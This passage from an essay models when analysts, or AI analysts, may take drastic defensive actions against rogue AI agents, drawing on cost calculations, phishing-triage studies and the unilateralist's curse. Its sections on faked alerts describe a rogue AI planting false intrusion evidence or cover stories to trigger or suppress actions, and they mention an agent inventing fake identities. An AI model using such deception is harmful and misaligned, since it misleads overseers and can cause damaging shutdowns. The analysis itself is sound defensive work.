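| Damage during the delay | None | $2.85 million |
| False actions | $1.8 million | $0.45 million |
| Total | $2.8 million | $3.8 million |

The junior makes more mistakes of both kinds, but the employer still saves $1 million per alert by avoiding the delay. If a false action costs $50 million, the total cost is $10 million with the junior and $5.6 million with the senior, so the employer should wait for the senior. The two arrangements cost the same when a false action costs about $17.4 million. These figures are invented, so a real employer would have to work out its own limit.

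The answer reverses if the senior replies in five minutes, because the delay then costs an average of $475,000 per alert, less than the $500,000 that the senior saves by missing fewer attacks. Waiting for the senior is then better even if false actions cost nothing. With these error rates, an employer whose seniors always answer within about five minutes does not need to delegate the decision.

### What analysts get wrong in practice

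The best recent figures come from a Microsoft experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The 52 who worked without AI recognized 79% of the malicious emails and wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless ones. About 12% of the emails in the underlying sample were malicious, close to the one in ten assumed above.

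More experienced analysts also make many mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) estimates from operational data that "Tier-2" analysts, who investigate alerts that first-line staff pass on, catch about 85–90% of real incidents and dismiss 70–80% of false alerts. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and do not publish the data behind this estimate.

Combining the two sets of figures is risky because sorting emails is different from investigating intrusions. But if the junior performs like Bono's analysts and the senior like the middle of the Tier-2 range, with 12% of alerts real and the other figures unchanged, the limit for a false action rises from $17.4 million to about $24 million. The change is small considering how many more mistakes both people now make. The model depends on the gap between junior and senior, and the gap in false actions is narrower here than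 in the invented example.

Seniority may also be a poor guide to skill. In Bono's experiment, analysts with no more than a year's experience recognized 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, probably because juniors do more of this work. If juniors also missed fewer attacks by rogue agents, letting them take actions that do little enough harm would be worthwhile no matter how fast the senior replied. Employers should therefore test both groups on the actual task before assuming that seniors are better at it.

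None of this shows how analysts behave when they can shut something down, because marking an email as malicious in an experiment does not cut off any customers. With a real system, they might take more care, or they might freeze. The employer would also have to count the harm from both reactions.

Better alerts would change the decision more than better analysts would. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts from an AI detector to be correct. If four in five alerts in the original example were real, the junior could act alone when a mistake would cost up to about $627 million, 36 times the earlier limit. Customers grade only a small share of their alerts, so 80.1% may not be typical. Alerts that call for disconnecting a company may also be much less reliable than average.

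*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support leaving critical security decisions entirely to AI. An employer might still consider giving the decision to an AI analyst. Amazon's agent caught 97.1% of simulated real incidents, more than the estimate for humans, and dismissed 73.4% of false alerts, which is within the human range.

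An AI analyst, like a junior one, needs limits on its authority. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested AI models as screeners of alerts in a simulation of a large technology company. The models removed 90% of the false alarms they saw but also dismissed 31–44% of the real attacks. AI screening worked better when fixed rules limited which alerts the model could close. In three simulations of a complete system with such rules, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it had to judge, but it dismissed four attacks in three further simulations.

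### Costs the model leaves out

The model leaves out the harm done by justified actions, but disconnecting a company cuts off its customers' service whether or not an attacker was inside. It also assumes that every action stops the whole attack, but pausing one agent would hardly have helped Hugging Face when about 700 agents were attacking it. The analyst has to compare the available actions, and a weak action that does little harm may be worth trying first.

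Damage seldom accumulates at a steady rate either. An intruder may spend an hour looking around and then delete everything in two minutes. A five-minute wait does almost no harm early in that hour but could be ruinous at the end of it, and the analyst usually does not know how far the intruder has got.

*C* should include harm to people outside the organization. If a cloud company disconnects a region, its accounts will show refunds and overtime but not a customer's missed wages. An employer that counts only its own losses will set the limit too high. Colonial's chief executive told senators that the company had not included outside harm in its planning, and its slow restart made the omission worse.

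### Alerts that an AI has faked

The model also takes *p* as given, but a rogue AI could change it. An AI trying to cut off a company's power could leave signs of an intrusion on the power company's computers and let a worried analyst switch the power off. It might not need to break into the controls.

If an AI sends an analyst ten fake warnings and the analyst has a 20% chance of acting on each, the chance of at least one harmful shutdown is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With a senior who has only a 5% chance of acting on each, it is still about 40%. This assumes the analyst judges each warning separately. Real analysts would probably become suspicious after the first few, and might then ignore a genuine one.

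Fake alerts also reduce how much an employer should delegate. If an organization normally gets ten alerts a week, one of them real, adding 90 convincing fakes reduces *p* from 10% to 1%. In the original example, the limit on what a junior may do alone falls from $17.4 million to about $1.6 million. The employer may not notice that the rule has become unsafe, because each fake looks like any other alert.

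The evidence that an AI could do this is indirect. An AI analyst dismissed more alerts about real attacks when Canale put cover stories into the parts of the records that an attacker could write to. An attacker with the same access could presumably invent incriminating records instead, though persuading someone to act may be harder than persuading them to dismiss an alert. The agent that created fake identities on GitHub showed that an AI may also invent a second witness.

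An analyst should therefore check a drastic alarm against a source that the suspected AI cannot write to. A pressure gauge that someone reads in person is much harder to fake than another line in the same log. If there is no time for that, the analyst can choose an action that would do little harm if the alarm were fake. An attacker gains very little by tricking an analyst into pausing one agent, but may achieve everything they wanted if the analyst shuts down the payment network.

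Testing an action in software first could also help. The system in *SENTINEL-RL* tries each proposed action on a copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as disconnecting the only working server that translates website addresses. Such a test cannot show whether the alert is genuine, but it may show that the requested action would cause the harm the attacker wants.

### Two hundred people with the same power

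An employer that trusts one analyst with a drastic action can take on much more risk by giving the same power to everyone with the same training. Suppose 200 analysts at a cloud company can each disconnect the same region. A misleading warning reaches all of them, and each has a 0.5% chance of acting on it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 hold back is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them disconnects the region. To reduce that risk to 1%, each analyst would have to act on only about one in 20,000 such warnings.

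Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for the group. In one of their examples, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but only one had to think it was a good idea, and in 1859 a grazier released a dozen or two.

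The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, which is also where *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins. The highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, an analyst who finds that colleagues have seen the same alert and left the region connected should wonder whether they know something he doesn't.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the risk that at least one person in a group takes a harmful action. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking the action is a good idea, and their errors are independent, that risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. (This *p* is different from the chance that an alert is real.) In one of their examples, *p* is about 16%, and with four people the overall risk is about half.

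Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid the curse. People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can demand stronger evidence before acting, and more of it as the group grows. The group can also agree to leave the decision to a vote, an institution or one of its members. Even letting the tallest person decide, they point out, would remove the group's bias towards acting, though it would leave everyone dependent on that person's judgement.

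A duty rota is a more sensible version of the same rule. All 200 analysts can train for the decision, but only the one on duty can disconnect the region. This cuts the chance of a false shutdown after the misleading warning from 63% to 0.5%. The others can still call that person or pause individual agents in their own area. The employer can restrict pauses less tightly because the curse is milder when mistakes are easy to undo, so an occasional wrong pause is tolerable even if all 200 analysts can each pause one agent.

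The 63% figure depends on the analysts making independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same misleading AI summary, they will tend to be wrong together, which makes it less likely that at least one will act wrongly but more likely that dozens will. In Bono's experiment, analysts who could see the AI's opinion missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly called safe, while those working without it missed 17%. An employer should therefore not treat agreement among analysts who use the same AI as strong evidence that they are right.

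*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people acting alone have done more good than harm, and claims that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support them. Bostrom and colleagues concede only that it is not clear that history would have gone better if everyone had followed their principle, and they add that people may remember successful rebels more easily than failed ones. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably would not have. An analyst whose superiors refuse to stop a dangerous agent may similarly be right to report it elsewhere. This possibility is a good reason to protect people who raise the alarm, but it only weakly supports giving all of them control of a cloud region.

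*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that some groups avoid the problem, because rational people would allow for their own fallibility. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, and calculate how much more cautious such people should be. But the calculation requires each person to know roughly how many others could act and how often they err. A tired analyst is unlikely to know this, so it is better for the employer to limit in advance how many people can act.

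Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem because any one person can block a justified action, as with Hawaii's two-person rule. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in a mathematical model of alert screening. When a human reviews every alert instead of a small share, false alarms that lead to action fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection of real attacks falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. Requiring a second approval makes sense before halting a payment network, but it would do more harm than good before pausing one agent.

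### Asking permission while the attacker acts

A rogue AI can act without asking anyone, so it may always be ahead of defenders who must wait for approval at every step. Vermeer raises a version of this problem with hunter/killer AI, because the controls that keep it obedient might make it too weak to defeat a "less constrained adversary". Approval rules could weaken a human security team in the same way.

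The objection is strong when an attack takes only minutes, and no approval process can fix that. It is less convincing as an argument for unlimited authority. Defenders own the machines and can cut their power. Vermeer notes that a rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices, while its opponents could use whole data centres. More importantly, defenders are there to keep the electricity on, which the attacker may not care about, so they gain little from acting faster if they disconnect customers as freely as an attacker would.

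One option is to decide before an attack which actions are allowed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes an "action envelope" for automatic defences. An accountable person sets out which actions the machine may take and within what limits, and people review those actions afterwards. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate. The machine may not take any other action without approval, even when there is no time to get it. An employer could write the same kind of list for a junior analyst, who could then block a compromised login at midnight without asking permission.

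The participants in RAND's exercise also wanted a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. But no list of permitted actions will cover every attack. An analyst who follows the list strictly will be too slow when the right action isn't on it, so he also needs someone to call.

Another option is to keep a senior on duty at all times. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes about five people, allowing for holidays. If each costs $400,000 a year, the rota costs $2 million. In the earlier example, cutting the wait from 30 minutes to five saves an average of about $2.4 million per alert, so one alert a year would justify the expense. A large attack could still overwhelm the senior. If 40 juniors call at once and each call takes five minutes, the last will wait more than three hours. The senior therefore needs backup and a way to make one decision for many similar cases.

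A short hold is useful when an action is too drastic to leave to the junior analyst but too urgent to delay. The junior imposes the hold at once and calls the senior. If the senior does not confirm the hold in time, it ends automatically.

Suppose that disconnecting a company by mistake costs $50 million if it lasts all day, but only $100,000 a minute for the first half-hour. A 30-minute hold on a false alert then costs $3 million. With the error rates and other figures from the original example, and a senior who judges each hold independently, the average costs per alert are:

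| Arrangement | Average cost per alert |
|---|---|
| The junior can disconnect the company for as long as necessary | $10.0 million |
| The senior decides after 30 minutes, with no hold | $5.6 million |
| The junior imposes a 30-minute hold, and the senior then confirms or ends it | $2.4 million |

The hold works here because it stops the attack at once and limits the cost of the junior's mistakes, but it depends on the senior checking the junior's decision. A senior who confirms every hold brings the average cost back to $10 million, the same as giving the junior full authority. The senior should look at the original evidence before reading the junior's conclusion.

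A hold is also safe only if the system returns to normal when the hold ends. Unblocking an internet connection may take seconds, but a factory furnace that has cooled down may need days to restart. An employer should test how long recovery takes before calling a hold a 30-minute action.

Cloud services already use automatic expiry for a related purpose. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving agents credentials that work only for a limited time, so that they do not "operate in perpetuity". An agent loses its access unless someone renews it, whereas a company regains its connection when a hold on it expires. The defaults differ because leaving an agent switched off usually harms few people, while leaving a company disconnected may harm thousands. If a junior analyst pauses one suspicious agent, the pause should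 therefore stay in force until somebody reviews it.

An attacker who knows that holds last 30 minutes may wait for one to end, or try to keep the senior from answering. The employer could let the junior renew the hold once if the evidence has become stronger. With unlimited renewals, a junior could keep the company disconnected all day, and an AI could cause this by faking a new alert every half-hour. If the first senior still has not answered after the first renewal, the decision should pass to a second senior.
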